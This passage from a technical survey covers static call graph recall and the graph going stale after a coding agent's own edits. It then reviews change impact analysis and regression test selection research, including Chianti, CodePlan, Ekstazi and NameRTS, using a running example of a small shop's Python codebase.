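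PyCG's recall is lower when measured against recorded calls. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) summarises two studies that used this method. On 39 Python projects from a collection called DyPyBench, PyCG's graphs contained 49% of the recorded calls, mainly because it does not model built-in types. That shortfall matters less to an agent than it seems, since a call to a list's `append` method does not depend on the project's own code. On 31 Java programs, static graphs reached a median recall of 88.4%. *Tai-e* (2022) compares its own Java analysis framework with three others and reports average recalls from 68% to 91%.

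| Programs | Graph builder | Answer key | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small Python projects | PyCG | graph drawn by hand | 69.9% |
| 39 Python projects | PyCG | recorded calls | 49% |
| 31 Java programs | static Java analysis | recorded calls | 88.4% (median) |
| Java programs | Tai-e | recorded calls | 91.3% |
| Java programs | Qilin | recorded calls | 83.5% |
| Java programs | Spark | recorded calls | 73.2% |
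| Java programs | Doop | recorded calls | 68.4% |

The rows cover different programs, so only the last four can be compared directly. Java's declared types probably explain much of its lead over Python, but they don't guarantee a sound call graph. On Android, where most apps are written in Java or the related language Kotlin, static tools missed 61% of the methods that ran, according to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski's summary of the 2024 study.

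Results on small test programs overstate how well these tools work on real projects. PyCG's developers wrote 112 small programs, each exercising one feature of Python, and PyCG's graph was sound (it missed no calls) on 103 of them. *CPyGraph* (2026), a framework that analyses Python's compiled form, is also sound on 103. On real projects PyCG misses about three calls in ten, because real programs combine features and use some that the test programs lack.

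Recall also depends on how it is counted. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) describes three measures. One averages over the places where calls occur, another counts the functions that the graph can reach from the program's starting points, and the third counts the calls made by the functions that ran. For PyCG, another group measured a recall of 0.76 with every function as a starting point, and 0.61 along chains that began at the application's real entry. The second number is closer to what an agent needs, because one missing edge breaks a chain of calls. If each edge were present with probability 0.7, independently of the others, a chain of three would be intact only about a third of the time.

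### A few gaps can cut off most of a program

Missing arrows are spread unevenly, so they affect some programs more than an average suggests. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski studied asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions. They built its call graph with Joern, a widely used code analysis tool, and in that graph 11 of 134 functions were reachable from the program's entry points. When they ran the program, the project's own integration script executed 86 of the other 123 functions, and further scenarios, some aimed at particular functions, raised the number to 113.

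Four missing arrows accounted for 50 of the 113 functions the graph missed. Asciinema stores the class for each subcommand, such as "record" or "play", as a value while it reads the command line, and later creates an object from the stored class. The graph had no arrow for that later step, so it missed everything the subcommands call. It missed another 23 functions because the program reaches them through a single parameter whose default value is a function.

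Many programs have a similar dispatcher, and `run_export` is a small one. Other gaps came from calls that are not written as calls in the source code. For example, Python runs set-up and clean-up methods around every `with` block and may run a function when code reads an attribute.

The researchers chose Asciinema and a second program, Sublist3r, because Joern's call graphs for them disagreed with PyCG's hand-drawn ones. On three other projects, they either found no disagreement or could not apply their method. The result therefore shows how badly a call graph can fail, but not how often. In Sublist3r, Joern marked 24 functions as unreachable, and 19 of them ran.

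The hand-drawn graphs also lacked 34 of the 145 direct calls recorded in asciinema and 21 of the 87 recorded in Sublist3r. Some of the 34 may not count as calls under the benchmark's definition, but the 21 are clearly omissions, so PyCG's measured recall contains some error.

For an agent, "no callers found" is weak evidence that a function is unused, especially in a program that chooses its functions at runtime. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried to make their pipeline report "unknown" when a function's surroundings looked incomplete. The rule caught 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema, mostly because those methods had names that mark them as private or special to Python. It caught none of the five security warnings in functions wrongly judged unreachable, because the calls missing from the graph were several steps further up and the rule inspects only the function and its file.

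### When the agent's own edits outdate the graph

A static call graph describes the code as it was when the graph was built. If a coding agent then renames `parse_amount`, adds a call or deletes a function, the graph is wrong as soon as the file changes.

Most tools update only the changed part of the graph instead of rebuilding all of it. Codebase-Memory stores a short fingerprint of each file. When a fingerprint no longer matches, the tool deletes that file's functions and arrows and parses the file again, which takes about 1.2 seconds. *LARGER* (2026) re-parses and re-links changed files in the same way when the repository moves from one commit to the next. *StateTape* (2026) updates the graph before each of the agent's writes reaches the repository, then looks for earlier notes that the write has made false. Updating outside libraries can take longer. In *Beyond Repository Boundaries*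 (2026), updating one library in the graph took from 0.30 seconds for 407 lines to 15.43 seconds for 5,621.

Re-parsing the changed file is not enough, because an edit can alter arrows that start in other files. If the agent renames `parse_amount` in `money.py`, the arrows to it from `cart.py` and `exporters.py` lose their target, although neither file has changed. The problem is harder for whole-program analysis. If the agent adds a new file that calls `discounted(Percentage(), total)`, the graph needs a new arrow from `discounted` to the `apply` method of `Percentage`, although both are in `discounts.py`, which the agent did not touch.

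The order in which a tool updates its call graph matters too. *GREPO* (2026), which builds graphs for many successive versions of a project, first updates the calls that each function makes and derives the lists of callers in a later pass. In a tool for agents, this order would leave the lists of callers briefly out of date, and an agent needs those lists before an edit.

After an edit, a tool that reads source code from disk but takes call edges from a stored graph can mix two versions of the code in one answer. Suppose an agent renames `parse_amount` to `parse_cents`, corrects the call in `cart.py`, and then asks the tool about `cart_total`. The tool returns the function's current text, which calls `parse_cents`, along with stored edges that still point to `parse_amount`. The agent may then try to fix a call that is already correct. An answer entirely from before the edit would be less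 dangerous because its parts would agree.

Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, measured how often this happens and proposed a remedy. Shi also wrote Codetrip, the tool that does best in the study. The main experiment made five scripted edits to a copy of Gin, a Go web framework: a rename, an added caller, a changed signature, a deletion and a move. After each edit, the test program queried the tool immediately and then at short intervals until the answer was fully up to date. It did this 30 times per edit, or 150 in all, under each of two policies. The first policy combined the current text on disk with the last finished graph. The second, Codetrip's remedy, required all parts of an answer to come from one version of the repository, even if the agent had to wait.

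The first policy gave two unsafe answers in 150 trials. One, after a rename, combined new text with an old arrow, and the other, after a deletion, was invalid. Both came less than a millisecond after the edit, and correct answers followed within 0.8 seconds. The second policy gave no unsafe answers in 150 trials. These counts are too small to show that the second policy is safer, because if two unsafe answers fell at random among the 300 trials, both would come from the same policy about half the time. The better reason to expect no unsafe answers from the second policy is that it is designed not to join parts from different versions. Under this policy, a correct new answer typically arrived 0.75 to 1.2 seconds after the edit.

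In a separate test of the rename, Shi ran 30 trials on each of three released tools. Codetrip never gave a mixed answer, while CodeGraph and codebase-memory-mcp (a later release of Vogel and colleagues' tool) gave one in every trial. All three eventually reached a correct state. Shi's set-up made the result for codebase-memory-mcp almost certain, because the tool did not update by itself and the test queried it before starting the manual update. The result is still a fair warning to anyone who runs the tool that way, since the old arrows stay until someone refreshes them.

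A language model usually takes more than a second to compose its next request, so the brief mixtures of versions in the main experiment would seldom reach a real agent. A long or manual update is the more practical danger. Shi's tests cover only Go code and don't include an agent, so they don't show how often a mixed answer leads to a worse edit. Codetrip's rule guarantees that the text and arrows in an answer come from the same version, but the answer can still lack arrows that the analysis never found.

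## How does impact analysis get from a planned edit to a list of what it may affect?

An agent that plans to change `parse_amount` needs only a list of the functions that could behave differently afterwards, which is much shorter than the whole call graph. Impact analysis produces this list. The simplest version starts at the function to be edited and follows the call graph backwards, first to the function's callers, then to their callers, and so on.

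### Following the arrows backwards

Write g →* f when a chain of one or more calls leads from function g to function f. The impact set of an edit to f is then

I(f) = { g : g →* f and g ≠ f }

For an edit that touches several functions, the impact set is the union of their sets. A short search computes it:

```python
def impact_set(callers, edited, max_depth):
    found = {}                     # function -> number of calls from the edit
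    frontier = [edited]
    for depth in range(1, max_depth + 1):
        next_frontier = []
        for f in frontier:
            for g in callers.get(f, []):
                if g != edited and g not in found:
                    found[g] = depth
                    next_frontier.append(g)
        frontier = next_frontier
    return found
```

`callers` stores the call graph in reverse, mapping each function to its direct callers. The test `g not in found` keeps the search from visiting a function twice, which matters when functions call each other in a circle. The search runs as follows on the shop's graph with a depth limit of three.

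| Depth | Looks up the callers of | Finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `parse_amount` | `cart_total`, `export_csv` |
| 2 | `cart_total`, `export_csv` | `render_invoice` |
| 3 | `render_invoice` | nothing |

All three functions the search found behave differently if `parse_amount` starts returning cents, but so do `run_export` and `load_report`, which it missed. The search therefore has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/5. With a depth limit of one, recall falls to 2/5 because the search also misses the function that prints the customer's invoice.

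The search misses `run_export` because the graph lacks its arrow to `export_csv`, which a better graph would include. Even a complete call graph wouldn't lead the search to `load_report`, which shares only a file with the exporter, but read and write edges like those of Hsu and colleagues could. Musco, Monperrus and Preux (2016), in *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing*, choose the direction of such edges so that a backward search can follow them. In their graphs of Java programs, arrows run from each method that reads an object's field (a stored variable) to the field, and from the field to each method that writes it. A backward search that reaches a writer then continues through the field to its readers. With similar edges for files, it would continue from `export_csv` through the exported file to `load_report`.

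Impact analysis can also use recorded runs. *Chianti* (Ren, Shah and colleagues, 2003) describes a technique by Law and Rothermel that lists every procedure that ran after the changed one or was still waiting for it to finish. Applied to a recording of the shop's `test_report`, it would list both `run_export` and `load_report`. It would also list any other procedure that happened to run later, and it covers only recorded runs.

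Ren and colleagues criticise an older technique that follows calls from the changed procedure to the procedures it calls, because this ignores the changed procedure's callers. In the shop, the technique would return an empty list for a change to `parse_amount`, which calls none of the project's own functions.

### Loud edits and silent ones

The formula does not depend on what the edit does, so all five edits in the table below have the same impact set, even though they affect callers very differently.

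| Planned edit to `parse_amount` | Effect on the direct callers | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Rename it | Their files fail to load | Python, as soon as it imports them |
| Add a required second argument | Their calls fail | A type checker, or any run that reaches the call |
| Add an optional second argument | They work as before, but may need to pass it | Nothing |
| Return cents instead of dollars | They compute wrong amounts | A test that compares amounts |
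| Make it faster with the same results | None | There is nothing to reveal |

A type checker compares how code declares its functions with how it uses them, without running the code. It would not catch the change to cents even if the shop's programmers had declared every type, because the new version returns a whole number and Python's type checkers accept a whole number wherever the code expects a decimal one.

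Hsu and colleagues make the same distinction between missing code and changed values. A deleted file or a renamed function produces an error that can stop the build, while a changed value can silently alter every behaviour that depends on it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites work by Jayasuriya and colleagues in which changes to the meaning of programming interfaces often passed syntactic checks and then caused failures in the code that relied on them. Coding agents also cause such failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a failed repair in which an agent's edits changed how a program represented certain keys internally, while an unedited file still assumed the old representation.

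If an agent renames a function when it changes the function's behavior, code that uses the old name fails with an error instead of silently misreading the result. For example, renaming `parse_amount` to `parse_cents` while changing what it returns stops `cart.py` and `exporters.py` from loading until somebody updates them, so the agent has to open both. This works only for direct users of the name, so `load_report` would go on reading 1250 as dollars.

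Impact analysis therefore matters most for silent edits, because only a test or an impact set will lead the agent to the code that depends on the old meaning. After a loud edit, the error messages already point to the direct callers. For the fifth edit, which preserves every result, the search still returns three functions, though none of them needs attention.

### When the list is too long to read

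Many chains of calls end at small helpers like `parse_amount`. If every function had three callers, a search to depth five would return 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 functions. An agent that opened all of them would fill its context window with mostly irrelevant code.

*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) examines 1,455 refactorings (restructurings meant to preserve behaviour) written by language models. Of these, 1,349 broke no caller that the study could detect. The other 106 included 69 that broke one to five callers and 17 that broke 21 to 50. A tool that follows dependencies only to a fixed depth will search further than the typical edit needs, but not far enough for the few that break the most callers.

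Musco and colleagues measured how accurately backward search predicts which tests an edit will break. They injected some 17,000 small faults into ten Java projects, for instance by replacing a plus with a minus. These are silent edits, since no signature changes. After each one, they ran the tests and compared those that failed with those that the search reached from the faulty method. For one fault in Apache Commons Lang, a library of general utilities, the search listed 30 tests, of which 7 failed, and missed another 7 that failed. Its precision was therefore 23% and its recall 50%.

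Richer graphs found more failing tests but also produced more false alarms. When the graph included subclasses that replace a parent's method, the share of faults for which the search listed every failing test rose by about 15 percentage points on average. Adding fields raised it by about 5 more. Both additions lowered precision, the share of listed tests that actually failed. For one type of fault in Gson, a library that converts Java objects to text and back, only 9% of the listed tests failed when the graph included subclasses.

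Musco and colleagues conclude that the basic graph offers the best balance, as judged by the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The margin was small, however. The basic graph scored best in 18 of the 50 combinations of project and fault type, and the graph with subclasses beat it in 16. The F-score also treats false alarms and omissions as equally bad, although an omission is worse for an agent. Some of the alarms counted as false are tests like `test_invoice_footer`, which can reach the changed code but happen not to depend on it.

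Several methods shorten the list, but each can leave out something that matters. Data-flow analysis keeps only the callers that a changed value can reach. Suppose the shop had a function `count_items` that calls `parse_amount` only to reject malformed prices and then returns the number of prices. Its result doesn't depend on the parsed amount, so the analysis would drop it, which is correct for the change to cents. But if the edit instead made `parse_amount` raise an error on negative amounts, `count_items` would start failing on refunds, and an analysis that followed only returned values would still drop it.

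Slicing applies the idea to single statements. A forward slice contains every statement that a given value can affect. A forward slice from the result of `parse_amount` would include the line of `export_csv` that writes each price but not the line that opens the file. According to Ren and colleagues, slicing takes more computation than building a call graph.

Ranking lists the functions most likely to be affected first, and the reader decides how far down the list to go. *GitCF* (2026) summarises an earlier study of four cues for where a change will spread: the same developer has edited the code before, it has changed together with the edited code in the past, it shares calls or variables with it, or it is in the same file. The change history can reveal links that are not visible in the code. If the shop's programmers once changed `export_csv` and `load_report` together, `load_report` would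 rank high even without an arrow. But *Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (2026) warns that developers often put unrelated edits into one commit, so some of these links are accidental.

Shared words are another cue, such as "export" in `run_export` and `export_csv`. Seedat (2026), in *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, combined text similarity with dependency links on a small payment system. Following links found items that shared no words with the change, and text similarity found helper functions that no link reached. The study covered only five scenarios, so it demonstrates the idea but doesn't measure how well it works on a large project.

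### Chianti: matching an edit to each test

The search above starts from one function, but a real edit may touch dozens. Chianti, a tool for Java programs by Ren and colleagues at Rutgers University and IBM, breaks the difference between two versions of a program into atomic changes of 12 kinds, such as "add a method", "delete a field" or "change a method's body". It then builds a call graph for each test and compares the graphs with the changes.

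The least obvious kind is a lookup change, in which the same call starts to run a different method. Suppose that `Voucher`, in the shop's `discounts.py`, at first had no `apply` method of its own. Calling `discount.apply` on a voucher would run the parent's version, which takes nothing off. If a programmer then adds `apply` to `Voucher`, `voucher_total` starts to subtract five dollars, although nobody has edited `voucher_total` or `discounted`. A tool that searched only from edited functions could miss this. Chianti records that a call to `apply` on a `Voucher` now has a new target and looks for tests whose graphs contain such a call. In Ren and colleagues' evaluation, 61% of the atomic changes were lookup changes and 17% were changes to method bodies.

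With P for the old program and T for its tests, the affected tests are

{ t ∈ T : the call graph of t in P contains a changed or deleted method } ∪ { t ∈ T : the call graph of t in P contains a call that a lookup change redirects }

For any affected test, Chianti can also list the changes that may explain a new result. The list includes the added and changed methods and the redirected calls in the test's *new* call graph, along with any other changes they need to compile. If an agent changed `parse_amount`, `render_invoice` and the stock code in one session and `test_invoice` then failed, the list would contain only the first two changes.

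Ren and colleagues ran Chianti on six months of changes to Daikon, a Java program that grew from 48,000 to 82,000 lines over that period. They grouped the changes by week into 20 edits, each containing between 31 and 11,887 atomic changes. On average, an edit affected 62.4% of the tests, but only 5.9% of its atomic changes could have influenced each affected test. When they extended the study to a full year, the averages were 52% and 3.95%.

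Chianti was thus much better at explaining a failing test than at narrowing down which tests might fail. But a week's edits are large, and a coding agent's single edit would probably affect fewer tests. In one week, 212 atomic changes affected no tests, which means no test covered the changed code. An agent that got this result for its own edit could take it as a warning that passing tests would prove nothing about the edit.

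Ren and colleagues checked their call graphs against the types of objects that appeared at runtime, but did not report how many of the tests flagged as affected actually changed their results. The tool was also slow. On 2003 computers, it took two to three minutes to find the affected tests once the call graphs existed, and about three more minutes to explain one test.

### CodePlan: impact analysis that directs a model

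Chianti analyses finished edits. *CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues, 2023) uses impact analysis to decide what a language model should edit next. The system, developed at Microsoft Research, starts from one or more seed edits, keeps a list of code that may need to change as a result, and works through the list until it is empty.

In the shop, the seed edit would be the change to `parse_amount`. CodePlan classifies the edit by comparing the function's old and new text. If the signature changed, it adds every caller to the list, along with any related methods in parent classes and subclasses. If only the body changed, it adds the callers only if the edit affects something visible outside the function, such as a returned value. Here it adds `cart_total` and `export_csv`. CodePlan then sends the model one function at a time, with the earlier edits, the reason for checking it ("`cart_total`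 calls `parse_amount`") and some related code. The model either edits the function or replies that it needs no change. When the list is empty, CodePlan runs a build or a type checker, and any errors become the seeds of another round.

After each edit, CodePlan updates its dependency graph but also checks the old version, so it can still find the callers of a function that the model has just renamed.

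CodePlan builds its list one step at a time, so it never has to read the whole impact set. If the model makes `cart_total` convert cents back to dollars, the total stays the same and `render_invoice` needs no visit. But this design can miss affected code. The model may decide that totals should be in cents too, and then `cart_total` needs no new code, because the same code adds cents or dollars. The model would reply that no change is needed. CodePlan extends its list only after a change to the text, so it would never reach `render_invoice`, and the customer would get the $2000 invoice.

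Bairi and colleagues tested CodePlan with GPT-4 on three migrations in C# and three smaller edits in Python, using the developers' changes as the correct answer. The comparison system used the same model and the same kind of context, but it found places to edit by running the build or the type checker Pyright and fixing the reported errors.

| Task | Pieces of code to change | Missed by CodePlan | Missed by error repair |
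|---|---|---|---|
| Logging migration, 91 files | 151 | 0 | 69 |
| Logging migration, 168 files | 438 | 0 | 101 |
| Test framework migration | 58 | 0 | 6 |
| Python edit T-1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Python edit T-2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Python edit T-3 | 11 | 0 | 10 |

CodePlan ended with a valid repository in five of the six tasks, and error repair in none. Error repair failed on T-2 and T-3 because Pyright reported no errors after the seed edits, so there was nothing to repair. One edit added an optional argument to a function, and the other made a function expect an extra entry in its input data. On T-1, a stricter Pyright setting did as well as CodePlan.

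The comparison covered only six tasks, and the system CodePlan was compared with could not search the code, as any current agent can. The result is still strong evidence that error messages are a poor guide to silent edits, but only weak evidence about what CodePlan would add to an agent with grep.

Later studies suggest that agents still need help with the part of the job that CodePlan automated. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) tested agents on large refactorings. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 changed about as many files as the developers did on tasks that required changes to five files or fewer, but far fewer than the developers on larger tasks. They usually found and edited the core files, then stopped before updating more distant call sites, configuration files and documentation. A list of the places still to be edited would address this failure, though newer models may need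 it less.

Other researchers have extended impact analysis. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) presents TRACE, which combines a trained model with programming tools to predict follow-up edits. Given a window of code and some earlier edits, the model identifies the lines to change with 69.6% precision. This is easier than finding the right window in a whole project. *From Ripple to Boundary* (2026) applies impact analysis in an industrial setting where engineers edit design diagrams and rule tables as well as code. It mechanically computes which of these a design change affects, so the model does not have to infer them.

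### How well do language models predict the rest of a change?

The graph might be unnecessary if a capable model could tell from the edit alone what else must change. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025), in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, tested this on 40 commits from Java projects. They identified the seed changes in each commit by hand, gave GPT-5 the names of the changed items and a link to the old code on GitHub, and asked what else would have to change. GPT-5's F-score was zero on at least half of the commits and 0.22 or more on a quarter of them. When the model also saw the text of the seed edits, it scored 0.40 or more on a quarter of the commits.

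The model had to browse the code through web search and reproduce each full name exactly, so a coding agent with direct access to the files would probably do better. The gain from showing the edit itself fits the distinction between loud and silent edits, since a changed function's name doesn't reveal which kind of edit it was.

The same group then gave models a static analysis to start from. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, labelled the changes in 263 commits from 22 Java projects and built a tool, katIA. It first lists everything directly linked to the seed changes, including callers, callees and the users of a changed field. A language model then removes items from the list and adds others, using the bug report but without access to the code.

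| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static list alone | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| List and GPT-5.4 Mini, one prompt | 18.7% | 19.8% | 15.8% |
| List and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one prompt | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| List and Qwen3 Coder Plus, one prompt | 32.2% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| List and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three agents | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

(The scores are averages over commits, so the F-scores cannot be calculated from the other two columns.) With one prompt, Gemini doubled the list's precision with almost no loss of recall, while GPT-5.4 Mini removed more correct items than it added. Splitting the work among three agents, the first of which gathered evidence for each item, raised recall by another ten points. The three agents took a median of 11.2 seconds per commit instead of 0.6.

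Even the best version missed two-thirds of what the developers went on to change, partly because the static list includes only direct links and is empty when the seed change adds new code. The experiment shows that models improve a static list, but Stengg and colleagues did not run the models without the list on the same commits, so we can't tell how much it helps them.

These scores also measure something narrower than the impact set, since an item counts as impacted only if the developers had to *change* it because of the seed. If the shop's owners converted cents back to dollars inside `cart_total`, `render_invoice` would count as a false alarm, although an agent would have been right to check it. The labels are also uncertain. When three of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 commits, any two of them agreed on about 51% of the items that either had marked as impacted,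 which is equivalent to an F-score of about 0.68. Their task was also easier than predicting impact from the seed, because they could see the finished change.

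## Which tests should be run after an edit, and how safe is the choice?

The agent has to judge each function in an impact set itself, whereas a test passes or fails. The shop's 20 tests are quick enough to run after every edit, but the full test suite for SymPy, a Python algebra library, takes about 23 minutes, and most of its tests are unrelated to any given edit. In *Names Are All You Need*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) traced 500 commits to SymPy and nine other Python projects and found that a commit affected 19% of the test files on average. Regression test selection tries to find those files without running the others.

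### When a selection is safe

The standard definition comes from Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*. Let P be the program before the edit, P′ the program after it, T the existing tests, and P(t) the output of P on test t. A selection method is safe if, for every program, edit and test suite, the set T′ that it selects satisfies

{ t ∈ T : P(t) ≠ P′(t) } ⊆ T′

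A safe method selects every test whose output the edit changes. It may also select many unnecessary tests, so running every test is safe.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, exactly which tests will give different output after an edit. Safe methods therefore look for a larger set that is easier to find, which includes the tests that run new or changed code and the tests that used to run code the edit deleted. Any other test runs the same statements as before, so it should give the same output.

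This reasoning assumes that only the code differs between the two runs. Rothermel and Harrold give the example of moving a program to a computer with less memory, where a test can fail without running any changed code. Random behaviour, dependence on the current time and contact with outside systems cause similar problems.

A safe selection finds every fault that the suite can reveal only if two more assumptions hold. First, each test must have passed on the old program, because a safe method may leave out a test that gives the same wrong answer before and after the edit. Second, someone must be able to recognise obsolete tests, which expect behaviour that nobody wants any more. In the shop, `test_money` is obsolete once the owners ask for cents.

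### Recording what each test runs

The most direct way to find the tests that run changed code is to record which code each test runs. Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, do this statement by statement. They represent the program as a control flow graph, with an arrow from each statement to every statement that can run next, and record which arrows each test follows. After an edit, their algorithm builds a graph of the new version and walks through both graphs together. Wherever an arrow leads to different statements in the two versions, the algorithm selects every test that followed that arrow in the old version.

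Rothermel and Harrold give the example of a program that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1, which produces an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. If a programmer rewrites the statement that handles the error, their algorithm selects only the test with −1. They prove that the algorithm is safe under their assumptions.

Ekstazi, a tool for Java, keeps much coarser records. While the tests run, it records which classes each test class (a group of related tests in one file) uses. After an edit, it compares a fingerprint of each compiled class with the stored one, ignoring differences that only matter to a debugger. It then selects every test class that used a changed class and updates their recorded dependencies as they run.

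*An Extensive Study of Static Regression Test Selection in Modern Software Evolution* (Legunsen, Hariri et al., 2016) measured Ekstazi on 985 versions of 22 Java projects. On average, Ekstazi ran 20.6% of the test classes, and testing took 68.2% as long as running everything. The time saved was smaller than the share of tests skipped, partly because comparing and recording also take time. In five projects whose full suites finish in under five seconds, Ekstazi was slower than running every test. It did best on slow suites, cutting the time for Commons Math's 109-second suite by about four-fifths.

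A later tool (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) improves on Ekstazi by considering whether a change alters what the program does. On 1,150 versions of 23 projects, it selected 41.7% fewer tests than Ekstazi and took 33.7% less time, with no loss of safety.

### Working out the dependencies from the code

A recording requires an earlier run of the tests, which a newly downloaded project may not have. Static selection needs only the code. Legunsen and colleagues built two versions of it. One selects a test if the call graph shows a chain of calls from the test to a changed class. The other links each class to the classes it mentions or extends, and selects a test class if a chain of these links leads from it to a changed class.

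| Method | Test classes run | Time, compared with running all tests | Versions in which it missed a test that Ekstazi selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekstazi (recorded) | 20.6% | 68.2% | does not apply |
| Links between classes (static) | 29.4% | 65.3% | 0.2% |
| Call graph (static) | 43.8% | 695.3% | 10.6% |

Two projects with extreme running times inflate the last average, but the call graph method was still slower than running every test for 16 of the 22 projects. Legunsen and colleagues judge the other methods against Ekstazi's selections, so their study cannot show which tests Ekstazi misses. They also count missed tests rather than missed failures, and some of the missed tests would have passed anyway.

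Surprisingly, the more detailed method did worse on every measure, mostly because of shared libraries. Java's standard library calls `toString` on whatever object it has to print. The call graph does not identify that object's class, so it gains arrows to every class with a `toString` method. In one version of Commons FileUpload, this made the call graph method select all 12 test classes, while Ekstazi selected six. Leaving the libraries out of the graph makes the analysis faster but loses the calls that pass through them. In one version of another project, the call graph method selected no tests, while the other two methods selected the same two tests. Links between classes avoid much of this trouble because a program normally has to mention a class somewhere to create an object from it.

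Both static methods fail when a program builds a name at runtime. Some tests in Commons Math take the name of one class, replace "StepInterpolator" with "Integrator", and create an object of the class with the resulting name. After a change to the integrators, both static methods missed nine test classes that Ekstazi selected. The shop's `run_export` also builds a name at runtime.

In the shop, a search through the call graph selects `test_money`, `test_cart`, `test_invoice` and `test_invoice_footer`. The footer test is a false alarm. The search misses `test_export` and `test_report` because both start at `run_export`, which has no arrow to `export_csv`. Following links between files finds both tests, since `jobs.py` imports `exporters.py`, which imports `money.py`.

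| Method | Tests selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call graph | money, cart, invoice, invoice_footer | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Imports between files | money, cart, invoice, invoice_footer, export, report | 5/6 | 5/5 |
| Recorded files | money, cart, invoice, invoice_footer, export, report | 5/6 | 5/5 |
| Recorded functions | money, cart, invoice, export, report | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Running everything | all 20 | 5/20 | 5/5 |

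(Rothermel and Harrold define precision differently, as the share of unaffected tests that a method leaves out. By their measure, the call graph selection scores 14/15.)

The table assumes that the shop's other 14 tests never load `money.py`. In a real Python project, they often would.

### Why Python is harder

When a program imports one file from a Python package, Python also runs the set-up files of every package that contains it, and these often import many more files. In Wang, Pradel and Liu's ten projects, the average test file loaded 83% of the source files. Judged by file dependencies, nearly every edit therefore affects nearly every test. A safe file-based method that they modelled on Ekstazi skipped only 7.4% of the test files and reduced the time taken by 3.1%.

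BabelRTS, an existing tool for Python, skips more tests by ignoring those indirect imports. It skipped 28.4% of the test files, but missed at least one affected file on 23.4% of commits. It skipped the largest share, 97.6%, on the plotting library Matplotlib, but was safe on only 14% of the commits there because it looked for the source code in the wrong folder.

Wang, Pradel and Liu's own tool, NameRTS, assumes that a name can refer to anything in the project with that name, rather than trying to work out which function a call reaches. It starts from the names in a test file and finds every function, class and shared variable with those names. It then does the same for the names that these use, and continues until it finds nothing new. If the search reaches changed code, NameRTS selects the test file.

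Common names such as `apply` would soon connect nearly all the code, so NameRTS prunes the search in two ways. First, for the functions whose names lead to the most other code, it continues only if an earlier run of the same test file executed the function. Second, it uses context to rule out matches, for example by requiring that a method an object calls on itself belong to the object's class or a related one.

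NameRTS also records names that tests look up at runtime. In the shop, an earlier run of `test_export` would have recorded `export_csv`, so the tool would find the link that the call graph lacks.

On the 500 commits, NameRTS skipped 69.9% of the test files, reduced testing time by 45.6% and selected every affected file on all but two commits. A test file counted as affected if running it executed a changed function. About a third of the files that NameRTS selected were unnecessary by this standard. One of the two failures was in Sphinx, a documentation tool, where an outside library calls one of the project's methods by name. NameRTS does not analyse libraries, so it missed the call. The other was in Pylint, which checks code for errors. An earlier test had left a result in a shared cache, and a later test used that result instead of running the function that NameRTS was tracking. NameRTS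 therefore wrongly treated the later test as not depending on that function.

### Predicting failures from history

In a very large codebase, an edit can affect too many tests to run them all on every change. Facebook, now Meta, faced this problem in its single shared repository and gave up safety for speed. Its engineers trained a model on many past changes and their test results to select the tests to run for each new change. In production, this halved the machine cost of testing changes, while the system still reported more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) also uses machine learning to choose tests for submitted changes.

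Past test results can reveal dependencies that a call graph lacks. If `test_report` had often failed after edits to `money.py`, a model could learn to run it after such edits, even though the shop's call graph does not connect the two. But new tests and new kinds of edits have no history to learn from.

The two success rates differ because a faulty change often fails several tests, and one failure is enough to report it. One failure is also enough for a service that only has to block bad changes, but an agent that has to repair the change needs to see the other failures too. Suppose the tests selected after the edit to `parse_amount` included `test_cart` but not `test_export` or `test_report`. The change would count as caught, but the agent would correct `cart_total`, see `test_cart` pass and submit code that still writes cents into the shop's sales files. The share of individual failures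 reported is therefore the more relevant figure for an agent.

### When the recording no longer fits

A recording shows what a test did in one run on one version of the program. New code can change a test's behaviour without altering anything the test ran. The lookup changes that Chianti tracks are one example. If `Voucher` gains its own `apply` method, a recording of individual functions would miss the edit, because none of the functions recorded for a test of `voucher_total` has changed. A recording of whole files would catch it, because `discounts.py` has changed.

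But suppose the shop loads every exporter in a certain folder. Adding a file to that folder can then change what the shop does, even though no existing file has changed. A recording of the files each test used would not include the new file.

Data and configuration create similar gaps. If the shop kept its tax rate in a settings file, an edit to that file would change no function, so a tool that recorded only function calls would not select the invoice tests. A tool that also recorded every file a test opens could catch this edit, but it would still miss a changed database, a new version of an outside service or a changed setting on the computer itself. Rothermel and Harrold assume in their safety argument that none of these change.

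An agent's own edits can also make a recording out of date. Suppose the agent changes `cart_total` to call a new function, `round_total`, without running the cart tests, and later edits `round_total`. The old recording contains no link between `round_total` and any test. A tool that compares the current code with the last recorded version would still select the cart tests, because `cart_total` has changed since then, but a tool that compares it only with the code after the agent's previous edit would miss them.

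### Tests that fail at random

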